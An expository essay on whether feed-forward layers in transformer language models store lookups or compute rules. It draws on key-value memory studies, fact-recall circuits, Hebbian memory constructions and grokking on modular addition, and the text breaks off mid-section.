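# Feed-forward layers in transformer language models: computation or lookup

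## What a feed-forward layer does, and what counts as lookup or computation

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. The input passes through a stack of blocks, dozens of them in a large model. Each block has an attention layer, which carries information from one place in the text to another, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each place separately. Papers also call the feed-forward layer the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) or the FFN. It is simpler than the attention layer but has more weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) count about 4d² weights in the attention layer of a typical block and 8d² in the feed-forward layer, where d is the length of the vectors the model works with. The feed-forward layer therefore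 holds about two thirds of the block's weights.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" popularized the description of these layers as a memory that matches its input against patterns and returns what it has stored with them. Other researchers have since found feed-forward layers adding numbers, assembling words from fragments, comparing quantities and adjusting the model's confidence, most of which does not sound much like lookup. How far these findings conflict with the earlier description depends on what "memory" means, and people have used the word for both weak and strong claims.

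### The residual stream and the two kinds of layer

A language model first cuts its text into tokens. A token may be a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The model converts each token into a vector of d numbers, its embedding, and from there on every token position has a running vector of its own, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Layers do not replace this vector. Each one takes a reading of it and adds a result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. If x is the stream at one position as it enters a block, then

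x′ = x + (output of the attention layer)

x″ = x′ + FF(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next block. At the top of the stack a last matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

Only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer applies the same weights to each position separately, so it can respond to two words together only after attention has brought information about them to the same position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". Then, in a clear case of lookup, one unit in the next feed-forward layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize".

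### The formulas

The plain feed-forward layer is

FF(x) = W_down · σ(W_up x).

The matrix W_up has m rows, where m is usually about four times d. Multiplying it by the vector x gives m numbers, one for each row. The function σ acts on each number separately. In the simplest case it is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero; many models use a smoother curve of similar shape. W_down combines the m results into a vector of length d, which the layer adds to the residual stream. Some models also have constant terms, called biases, which one can fold into the weights by giving x an extra component that always equals one.

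Each of the m hidden units is a neuron. Neuron i has one row of W_up, call it k_i, and one column of W_down, call it v_i. Multiplying out neuron by neuron gives the same layer in another form:

FF(x) = Σ_i a_i v_i, where a_i = σ(k_i · x).

The number a_i is the neuron's activation. In the memory vocabulary k_i is its key and v_i its value, and the output of the layer is a sum of value vectors, each weighted by how strongly its key responded to the input. (Attention has "keys" and "values" too. They are different objects, and the overlap of names is unlucky.)

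Many recent models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out in several forms:

FF(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

The sign ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them through σ, and multiplies the two. This requires a third weight matrix, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. The gated layers still predicted missing text better. Log-perplexity, an error measure, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with a gated variant called SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation, attributing the success to "divine benevolence". Llama and OLMo models use SwiGLU, and Gemma models use a close relative, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025).

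With gating, the layer's output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, but the weight on each becomes a_i = σ(g_i · x)(u_i · x), where g_i and u_i are the neuron's rows in W_gate and W_up. It is less clear which vector now serves as the key. *MemoryLLM* (2026) keeps u_i as the key and treats the gate as controlling how strongly each memory cell contributes. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that when a gated neuron is strongly active, its activation is close to the product of g_i · x and u_i · x. The neuron then responds mainly to one direction in the input, which is the sum of u_i and g_i when the activation is positive and their difference when it is negative. On that account, a gated neuron is two memory entries, one that adds the value vector and one that subtracts it. But the formula fits equally well with a neuron that combines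 two separate quantities, since multiplication is an obvious way to do so. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that read one of the numbers being added through the gate and the other through W_up.

### Three claims under one name

Someone who calls a feed-forward layer a key-value memory may be making any of these claims:

- Algebraic claim: the output of the layer is a sum of value vectors weighted by activations.
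- Content claim: the keys match recognisable patterns in the text, and the values favour particular tokens.
- Storage claim: the layer holds one entry per input, or per narrow class of inputs, and returns it when that input comes.

The algebraic claim is true of every feed-forward layer, even one with random weights, because it restates a matrix multiplication. Geva and colleagues derive it from an older design called a neural memory, which computes softmax(x · Kᵀ) · V, and note that a feed-forward layer differs only in leaving out the softmax, the step that makes the weights applied to V sum to one. This resemblance holds regardless of training, so it cannot be evidence about what a trained layer does.

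Only the content claim and the storage claim can be false, and either can be false while the other is true. A neuron that fires whenever the result of an addition lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range, fits the content claim, because its key matches a pattern anyone can state and its value favours particular tokens. But it does not store the answer to any addition. The model produces the right answer only by adding together the outputs of many such neurons with different ranges and patterns. Conversely, a layer would fit only the storage claim if it stored a list of facts but spread each fact over hundreds of neurons, none of which fires for a pattern anyone can describe. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found something close to this. It traced the ability of one model, Pythia 2.8B, to recall the sports of 1,500 athletes to five feed-forward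 layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not fully explain how those neurons did it.

The storage claim must also include the condition that no description much shorter than a table would do, which the same team supplies in the fourth post of its series on fact recall. Without that condition, the claim is as empty as the algebraic one, because on any finite list of inputs every neuron is equivalent to a table of its own activations, say 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and so on, and the whole layer is a sum of such tables. This is true even of a network that has learned a general rule.

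Lookup can be defined as returning an output stored for one input or a narrow class of inputs, which fails for inputs that were never stored. Computation applies a rule to parts of the input, so it also produces correct outputs for combinations absent from training.

Lookup and computation are defined here as mechanisms, and some tasks reveal more than others about which mechanism a network uses. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in naming Donovan Mitchell's team. Google DeepMind calls this kind of task pure memorisation, and a network can solve it only by storing the answers. Showing that feed-forward layers recall arbitrary facts, however thoroughly, is therefore little evidence of what they do in general. The informative tasks are those with a rule, because a network could either apply the rule or store the answers. English plurals are a mixed case,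 since adding "s" mostly works but "children" has to be stored separately.

### The larger of two digits

Returning the larger of two digits, x and y, is about the smallest such task. The input has twenty slots, ten for each digit, with a 1 in the slot for each digit's value and 0 elsewhere.

A table needs 100 neurons, one per pair. The neuron for (7, 3) adds the slot for "x is 7" to the slot for "y is 3" and subtracts 1, so that after the ReLU its activation is 1 for that pair and 0 for the other 99. Its value is 7. The remaining neurons follow the same recipe. (The one for (0, 0) has the value 0 and is there for completeness.)

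Two neurons can do the same work:

max(x, y) = ReLU(y) + ReLU(x − y).

Two neurons can compute the larger digit from the same twenty slots. The first weights the slots for y by 0 to 9, so it outputs y. The second computes x in the same way and subtracts y. If x is larger, the second neuron outputs x − y, and the two outputs add up to x. Otherwise it outputs zero, and the total is y.

If we delete the table's entry for (7, 3), the table returns 0 for that pair because no neuron fires. The two-neuron layer still returns 3 + 4 = 7, even if nobody considered that pair when choosing the weights. Both layers output a sum of value vectors weighted by activations, with a key and a value for every neuron. Since the first is a clear case of lookup and the second a clear case of computation, we can't use the key-value form to distinguish the two.

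Many layers fall between lookup and computation. For example, nine neurons can also find the larger of two digits. Neuron t, for each t from 1 to 9, fires when both digits are below t, and each neuron that fires subtracts 1 from a constant 9. For 7 and 3, neurons 8 and 9 fire and the result is 7. Each neuron matches a pattern that is easy to state, consistent with the content claim, and none stores the answer for any pair. By the definitions above, this layer computes, because it gives the right result for new combinations of familiar digits. But it needs a separate neuron for every threshold, so it still somewhat resembles a list.

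| Layer | Neurons for numbers 0–9 | Neurons for numbers 0–99 | Digit pairs that go wrong on removing one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | 100 | 10,000 | at most 1 |
| One neuron per threshold | 9 | 99 | between 1 and 81 |
| ReLU(y) + ReLU(x − y) | 2 | 2 | 45 or 90 |

### Features, superposition and the instruments

Unlike the designer of a toy layer, nobody knows what every neuron in a trained model is for, and single neurons may not be the right units to study. Researchers therefore talk about features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions in the space of activations. A direction can involve one neuron or many.

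In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which two features share a single number h. If one feature raises h and the other lowers it, ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second. This works only if the two seldom occur together, because when they do, they interfere and both readings are wrong. A network that packs features this way will have neurons that fire for several unrelated things. Such neurons fit poorly with the idea that each key matches one pattern, even if the network only does lookup.

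The usual way to read a value vector is the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding directly to the vector and gives every token a score. High scores show which tokens the neuron promotes. The method works best in late layers and tends to return noise in middle ones. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) attributes the noise to middle layers representing information in a rotated frame that the unembedding does not fit. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that for two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. It proposes the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer. An unreadable value vector is therefore weak evidence against the content claim, unless it comes from near the top of the stack.

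A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of activations. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained probes to predict the answers to arithmetic problems at every layer of Llama-3-8B. Accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19, whether the problem was written in symbols, Python code or words. This shows where the answer appears but not how it got there, because a probe could read a stored sum as easily as a computed one. It also doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds, so Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence and require an intervention for anything near the top.

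The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers set a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching is more selective. In the version Heimersheim and Nanda describe, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with its saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named.

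Patching activations from an intact run into a corrupted one shows which components suffice to restore an answer, and patching in the other direction shows which ones the answer needs. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but corrupting either the neuron or the attention component before it loses the answer. A researcher who only patched intact activations into corrupted runs would therefore miss the attention component. Ablation can understate a component's role because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one. In a case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the other components made up about 70% of the lost effect.

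Transcoders replace the layer altogether. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a much wider layer to imitate the original, with the loss

‖FF(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁.

TC(x) is the transcoder's output, and z(x) is the list of its activations. The first term penalizes poor imitation of the feed-forward layer. The second penalizes activity, so only a few units fire on any input, and those few are easier to interpret than a large number of neurons.

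Transcoders are biased toward making a layer look like lookup, because they have key-value form by construction and their training rewards sparsity. The hundred-neuron table reproduces the two-neuron layer exactly with one active neuron per input, while the rule often needs two, so rewarding sparsity gives no advantage to the rule. Narrow, entry-like features in a transcoder are therefore poor evidence that the original layer was a table. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a separate problem. Across 13 published transcoders, a substantial share of the features active in late layers were close copies of single neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match how the original layer responds to small changes in its input.

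### Tests that could tell the difference

The most direct test uses inputs absent from training, as with the pair (7, 3), because a table fails on inputs that a rule can still handle. Mistakes can also reveal a rule. A model that writes "childs" has overextended one and cannot have copied the word from an entry. However, nobody can list what a large model has not seen in training, and the web surely contains most small sums. For a clean result, researchers train small models from scratch on a known part of all possible inputs and hold back the rest for testing.

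Reuse across tasks is easier to check in a large model. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses both for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Naganna and colleagues found neurons shared across arithmetic written in symbols, code and words. These findings are evidence against a separate store for each wording or topic, but they are compatible with a single table of sums that every task draws on, so reuse alone does not show that the model applies a rule.

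Another test is how far the weights can be compressed. If a short formula reproduces what a group of neurons does on every input, and the formula doesn't get longer as the range of inputs grows, there is little reason to call those neurons a memory. For example, two neurons can compute the larger of two numbers of any size, while a lookup table for the same task grows with the square of the range. The test is conclusive only when such a formula is found, because a failed search may have missed one.

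Finally, the pattern of errors after a targeted ablation can help distinguish lookup from computation. Removing a neuron from the table of digits breaks the answer for at most one pair. When Feucht and colleagues set their 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, to zero, accuracy on additions of numbers up to 100 fell from 95% to 24%. There are 10,000 such additions, and a store with one sum per neuron would have lost at most 28 of them. Superposition weakens this inference, because removing a neuron that takes part in many stored entries would also break many answers. Looking at which answers break can help separate the two cases. Removing ReLU(x − y) from the two-neuron layer breaks exactly the 45 pairs in which x is larger, whereas removing a neuron that takes part in 45 unrelated entries would break 45 pairs with nothing in common.

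## The view that feed-forward layers are memories throughout

In the strongest version of the memory view, every feed-forward layer works by storing and returning memories, whatever the task. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, extend this view to attention and distinguish the two by how long the memories last. Attention holds associations from the current text, such as the surname of a person just introduced, and discards them when the run ends, while feed-forward layers hold associations learned in training and stored in the weights, such as the name of a celebrity.

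### Patterns in, words out

In the original experiment, Geva and colleagues used a fairly small model, a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they computed the activation on every sentence in the training set, cut off after each word, and kept the 25 sentence beginnings with the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

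The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow, and often the texts simply ended in the same word. One key in layer 5 responded to text ending in "press", whether the word referred to pressing a button or to a press conference. From layer 10 upwards the patterns had more to do with topic. For example, a key in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

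Geva and colleagues then read each value with the logit lens and compared its top-scoring word with the word that came next in the text that activated the key most. If a neuron stores what follows a pattern, the two words should often match. In layers 1 to 10 they almost never did, and above that the rate rose to 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, but this baseline is easy to beat, since a value that favoured "the" would also match far more often than a random word. The near-zero rate in lower layers is weak evidence against the view, because the logit lens is unreliable there.

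The experiment is good evidence that keys respond to something recognisable when they are most active, but much weaker evidence about what they usually do. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so an average neuron must fire on at least a tenth of all inputs. That is some ten million places in the training text, of which the students saw 25.

Geva and colleagues also checked whether the layer's output resembled any single memory. In every layer, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its neurons for at least about 68% of inputs. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, the word to predict was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. They suggest that single neurons may "cache" very common patterns and that everything else requires combining many neurons.

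This is compatible with the memory view, because a pure store can also return mixtures. Zhong and colleagues calculate how much interference to expect from a ReLU layer with N random keys and values of dimension d when the input matches one key exactly. The squared length of the interference is about N/(2d) times that of the matching value. At the usual width of N = 4d, this ratio is 2, so the interference would be larger than the matching value even in a layer that only stored values. Trained keys are not random, but the calculation shows that we can't tell whether a layer stores or computes just from seeing that its output is blended.

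### From next words to concepts

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) dropped the next-word test and asked what the values promote in general. Annotators read the 30 top-scoring tokens for each sampled value vector from the same Wikipedia model and GPT-2, looking for anything that at least four of the tokens had in common. One GPT-2 value promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

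This study had a proper control, random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In the Wikipedia model, 55% of top tokens belonged to some pattern, against 23% for the random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The patterns also appeared in all layers, unlike the next-word matches.

The values mostly work by pushing tokens up. Geva and colleagues looked at the ten strongest contributions to a layer's output whenever a feed-forward layer in a larger GPT-2 changed the leading token. For tokens that took the lead and kept it, the largest push upwards averaged 8.5 and the largest push downwards 4.9. Tokens that lost the lead received pushes of about equal size in both directions, so they fell mainly because others rose. (In the last few layers strong downward pushes do appear.)

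Geva and colleagues picked ten neurons whose values promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at a high level. As expected, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8% on 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

This is better evidence for the content claim than the next-word matches were, and a causal test supports it. It is only weak evidence for the storage claim. A value that promotes words for drinks is useful in many sentences, and a layer that computed its answers would also need outputs like this. Naganna and colleagues use the same key-value form even for their arithmetic neurons.

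### The same reading in newer models

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared raw neurons with transcoders and sparse autoencoders in five models, the largest of them Gemma-2-9B. Transcoders and sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. Researchers train these substitutes because they expect raw neurons to be hard to interpret. If each neuron already has a recognisable key, the substitutes should add little.

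In one of their tests, a language model reads texts that activate a feature, writes a short description, and then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the feature. A perfect score is 1.

| Features described | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Raw neurons, keeping only the ten most active | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.82 |
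| Transcoder | 0.79 | – |
| Neurons of a model with random weights | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Ye and colleagues rightly stress how close the raw neurons come to the substitutes. For the memory view, though, the last row matters more, because it shows that neurons can be describable even when the model has learned nothing. The neurons of a model with random weights score 0.68, only 0.03 below the trained neurons of Gemma-2-2B.

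One author also judged 50 features of each kind by hand, without knowing where each came from, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the raw neurons, 35 of the sparse autoencoder's features and 23 of the transcoder's. Raw neurons are therefore nearly as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features partly because most of both are hard to interpret.

This is far fewer than a pattern for every key. The two studies used different models and standards, and students in the earlier study could count anything that recurred in three of 25 texts. Still, anyone who knows only the earlier result will overestimate how many neurons in a newer model have a key that a person can describe.

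It is also unclear what the memory's entries would be. Only 5.7% of the raw neurons had a transcoder feature pointing in nearly the same direction, and 41% had none that was even roughly similar. The neurons and the transcoder features are about equally readable by the automatic test, but they describe the same layer with mostly different entries. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, which is a reason to prefer the neurons. But this sparsity doesn't show that the layer is a memory, because a layer that computes can be just as sparse.

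### Athletes and their sports

The best support for the storage claim comes from factual recall. In posts from December 2023, Google DeepMind reduced Pythia 2.8B to the parts it needs to name an athlete's sport. For athletes whose first name and surname are one token each, attention in layers 0 and 1 moves the first name to the surname's position. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then produce an output from which a linear probe can identify the sport as baseball, basketball or American football. This reduced model was right for 86% of a filtered set of names.

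The five layers receive the two names as a sum of vectors. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a purely linear layer that gave both of them a high basketball score would also have to give one to "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan", because the vectors for the two real players add up to the same total as the vectors for the two mixed names. A neuron like those in the table of digit pairs can avoid this by computing ReLU(is Michael + is Jordan − 1).

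The simplest hypothesis was therefore that neurons of this kind recognise whole names and return everything the model has stored about the person. This would be close to the key-value account in Geva and colleagues' first paper. Google DeepMind tested the hypothesis in several ways, and it failed.

If it were true, the neurons that matter for one fact about Michael Jordan should matter for his other facts too. The team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts. The effects were nearly uncorrelated from fact to fact, except for two facts whose answers were both years. The team also measured how far each neuron responds to a full name over and above its response to the two halves:

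E(both names) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither),

where E is the average activation. This is zero for a neuron that merely adds the names together and positive for one that requires both. Among the neurons with the most direct effect on the answer, a median of only 23% of this quantity arose in the neuron's own activation function. Earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

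A second hypothesis was that the first few of these layers scramble each name into a unique code and later ones look it up. A probe should not be able to predict the sport from a scrambled code, but its predictions improved with each layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The team rejected the strict version of the hypothesis and kept a looser one, in which the scrambling is only partial, though they admitted that this version is very hard to falsify.

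One neuron in layer 5 does look like a memory entry. It is more active for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time, and setting its activation to its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also fires on "External" in the heading "External links".

The team's best guess was that the mechanism has little further structure to find. They based this more on the task than on the failed searches. Recalling athletes' sports is almost pure memorisation, so training has no regularity to exploit, and any weights that give the right answers will do, however disorganised. They recommend treating these layers as one large table from names to representations, much like the token embedding table at the bottom of the model. A similar retrieval account exists for words that the model assembles from fragments.

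This is a reasonable argument about memorisation, but the team did not extend it to feed-forward layers in general, and expected most of the interesting computation to happen in middle and late layers. A failed search also doesn't prove much when there are so many more neurons than facts. If the team is right, the five layers perform the lookup together, and the key and value of a single neuron explain very little of it.

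### A memory built by hand

How could a layer store facts without giving each fact its own neurons? Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, answer this by building one. They start from an old design called a Hebbian memory. Suppose that each fact links a vector p_i, say for France, to a vector r_i, say for Paris. The memory is a single matrix,

W = Σ_i r_i p_iᵀ, which gives W q = Σ_i (p_i · q) r_i

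when multiplied by a query q. The result is a sum of all the stored answers, each weighted by how similar its p_i is to the query. (These pairs are facts. They are not the keys and values of individual neurons.)

Garcia and colleagues then prove that every feed-forward layer can take this form. Write the layer as FF(x) = W_down φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of neuron activations. Run it on F example inputs x_i, record the outputs y_i, and let S be the average of φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ over the examples. If S has an inverse, then for any input z at all

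FF(z) = (1/F) Σ_i K(x_i, z) y_i, where K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z).

The output is a sum of recorded outputs, weighted by a similarity measure K. Since y_i = W_down φ(x_i), the right-hand side equals W_down S S⁻¹ φ(z), which simplifies to W_down φ(z).

The theorem doesn't prove the memory view, because it holds for any weights and almost any choice of examples. It even holds for the two-neuron layer that computes the larger of two digits as ReLU(y) + ReLU(x − y). Suppose we record this layer's output for only two pairs, 7 for (7, 3) and 5 for (2, 5). For (6, 4), the theorem's formula gives each recorded output a weight of one half, and half of 7 plus half of 5 is 6. For (9, 4), the weights are 1.25 and 0.05, and the total is 9. Both answers are right, though neither pair was among the examples. The theorem lets us describe a layer that plainly follows a rule as a "memory" of two examples, so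 it is a more elaborate version of the algebraic claim.

The construction is a more substantial result. It uses a gated layer without the function σ:

FF(x) = W_down (W_gate x ⊙ W_up x).

Garcia and colleagues fill W_gate and W_up with random numbers and set W_down to Σ_i r_i φ(p_i)ᵀ. That is the whole recipe, and it involves no training. The similarity between a stored p_i and a query q is then roughly (p_i · q)². For vectors of length one in random directions, this is about 1 for the matching fact and about 1/d on average for any other, so the right answer stands out until there are too many facts. With m neurons and F facts, the right answer's score beats every wrong one by at least

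1 − C √(F log F / (m d)),

where C is a constant. The lead stays positive as long as the number of weights, which is proportional to m times d, grows in step with F log F. No design can improve on this growth rate if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because picking one answer out of F takes about log F bits. Earlier studies had measured a similar rate in trained language models, and Garcia and colleagues offer the first theoretical explanation of it. A gated layer with one neuron per fact is far more wasteful. It spends 3d weights on each fact, or about 12,000 when d is 4,096, whereas log F is only about 20 for a million facts (constant factors aside).

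The best variant of the construction, which fits the matrices to the facts by least squares, still needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a layer trained by gradient descent.

Transformers can use feed-forward layers constructed to store facts, at least in small experiments. Attention never delivers exactly the stored vector, so the layer must score the right answer well above the others. Garcia and colleagues froze constructed layers inside one-layer transformers and trained the rest of the network to find a key among junk tokens and return its answer. The constructed layers worked with at most three times as many weights as a trained layer needed. They also edited facts about books and authors by replacing a trained fact-storing layer with one that stored the revised facts. When 10% of the facts were changed, this method scored 0.999 on a standard editing measure, compared with 0.550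 for the best existing method.

These transformers all have a single layer. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues describe how pretrained models store facts as an open question.

The construction also doesn't match the earlier evidence for the memory view. Its reading weights are random, so no neuron matches a pattern that anyone could describe, and every neuron takes part in every fact. The storage claim is true of this layer, but the content claim is not. The evidence from the Wikipedia model supported the content claim instead, since its keys were readable but there was no sign of one entry per input.

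More importantly, a proof that a layer can store facts efficiently does not show that trained layers do only that. The measured storage rate of language models also does not imply that facts use up all their weights, since a growth rate does not determine the constant factor, and much of the capacity could serve other purposes.

### How far the label stretches

Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, studied a synthetic task in which the right operation depends on the input. Attention alone could not perform the task, which required a nonlinear feed-forward layer. Inside that layer, they found separate groups of neurons for different operations, such as taking a sum or a maximum. Ablation showed that each operation depended only on its own group. More general neurons directed the input to the right group.

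Rahman and colleagues call this arrangement a content-addressable key-value memory, and in the same abstract they call the feed-forward layer a "dynamic computational engine". The ablations don't show whether each group applies a rule or holds a table, so lookup remains possible. But if choosing an operation and carrying it out counts as memory, it is hard to think of anything a feed-forward layer could do that wouldn't count.

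A defender can accept this and reply, with some justification, that a description may be useful even if it excludes very little. Zhong and colleagues treat attention and feed-forward layers as the same kind of object, which lets them measure both on one scale. To retrieve one of N stored items reliably, a linear memory needs vectors whose length grows in proportion to N. The ReLU of a feed-forward layer only halves the interference, while the exponential in attention reduces the required length to about the square of log N. This comparison suggests which parts of one kind of layer might improve the other. The same way of thinking led to the construction by Garcia and colleagues and to *MemoryLLM*, whose feed-forward layers are separate from the residual stream and work as memories indexed by token.

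None of this is evidence about how ordinary models work, and *MemoryLLM* gives a weak reason to doubt the strong view. Turning down the feed-forward contribution harmed its model less than it harmed conventional models, which suggests that ordinary feed-forward layers do more than a table indexed by token can. Calling the layers memories can also distract from other useful questions. In work on retrieval from long texts, *More Than Memory* (Yang, 2026) scaled the output of one feed-forward layer at a time to see whether it pushes the model towards the correct answer or away from it, which a list of what the layer stores would not show.

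The reply also limits what the defender can argue. If "memory" covers the two neurons that compute the larger of two digits, nobody can cite the memory view against a finding that a feed-forward layer does arithmetic by a rule.

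## The view that feed-forward layers compute: modular addition in small models

On the computation view, a feed-forward layer can apply a rule, using one set of weights for every combination of inputs. This is compatible with feed-forward layers also storing facts. The clearest supporting example of ordinary training producing a rule comes from small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo a prime. Addition modulo 113, for example, is ordinary addition except that you subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Researchers have recovered almost all of the algorithm that some of these networks use.

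### Success on unseen pairs

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that small networks could go from chance to perfect accuracy on held-out examples long after they had fitted the training examples. They called this delayed success grokking.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers one such network, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its feed-forward layer. The network reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and predicts the sum modulo 113. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it had memorised them but still failed on the rest. At around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

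A table of pairs can't do this, because it has no entry for the roughly 8,900 pairs that the network never saw. At most, a table could treat 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 as one entry, which would cover about 30% of the unseen pairs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, saw this early in the training of a similar network, which adds the vectors for its two inputs, so its output doesn't depend on their order. Once it had memorised the training pairs, it gave correct answers only for those pairs and their reversed versions.

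A table could instead hold entries for single numbers. The network's embedding is such a table, with a vector for each of the 113 numbers. But a table of single numbers contains no sums, so the rest of the network has to produce them by combining entries.

### Adding angles

Modular addition is the rule people use to add hours on a clock. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°. A full turn returns to the same point, so 420° is the same position as 60°, which is 2 o'clock. This matches the arithmetic, since 8 + 6 is 14, or 2 modulo 12.

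A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine. Let w be the angle per step, here 30°. Then 8 becomes (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 becomes (−1, 0). Two standard identities give the cosine and sine of the total:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 8 and 6 they give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the coordinates of 60°. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score

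cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate. This last step is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate c, which the value vectors and the unembedding can supply.

A single circle does not clearly separate the right answer from nearby wrong ones. On the clock, when the answer is 2, the wrong answers 1 and 3 still score 0.87. With 113 numbers evenly spaced in order, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with different step sizes. At frequency k, moving from one number to the next turns the angle by k/113 of a full circle. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps make 112/113 of a full circle. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network adds up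 the scores from all its circles, and only the right answer scores high on every one.

Nanda and colleagues found five of the 56 possible frequencies in their network (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned different sets of three or four. To check that the network relies on these frequencies, they removed parts of its internal signals and measured the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer little probability. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

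| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only ten directions in the neuron activations (a cosine and a sine per frequency) | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing everything outside the five frequencies made the network slightly better, presumably because it removed noise and leftovers from memorisation. Removing the ten directions made it perform worse than guessing. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing all 433 activations with the formula's values raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

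### Which layer does the multiplying

The identities contain products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), and a purely linear layer can't multiply two parts of its input, just as it can't tell Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan from the same names mixed up. Neurons can multiply indirectly, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

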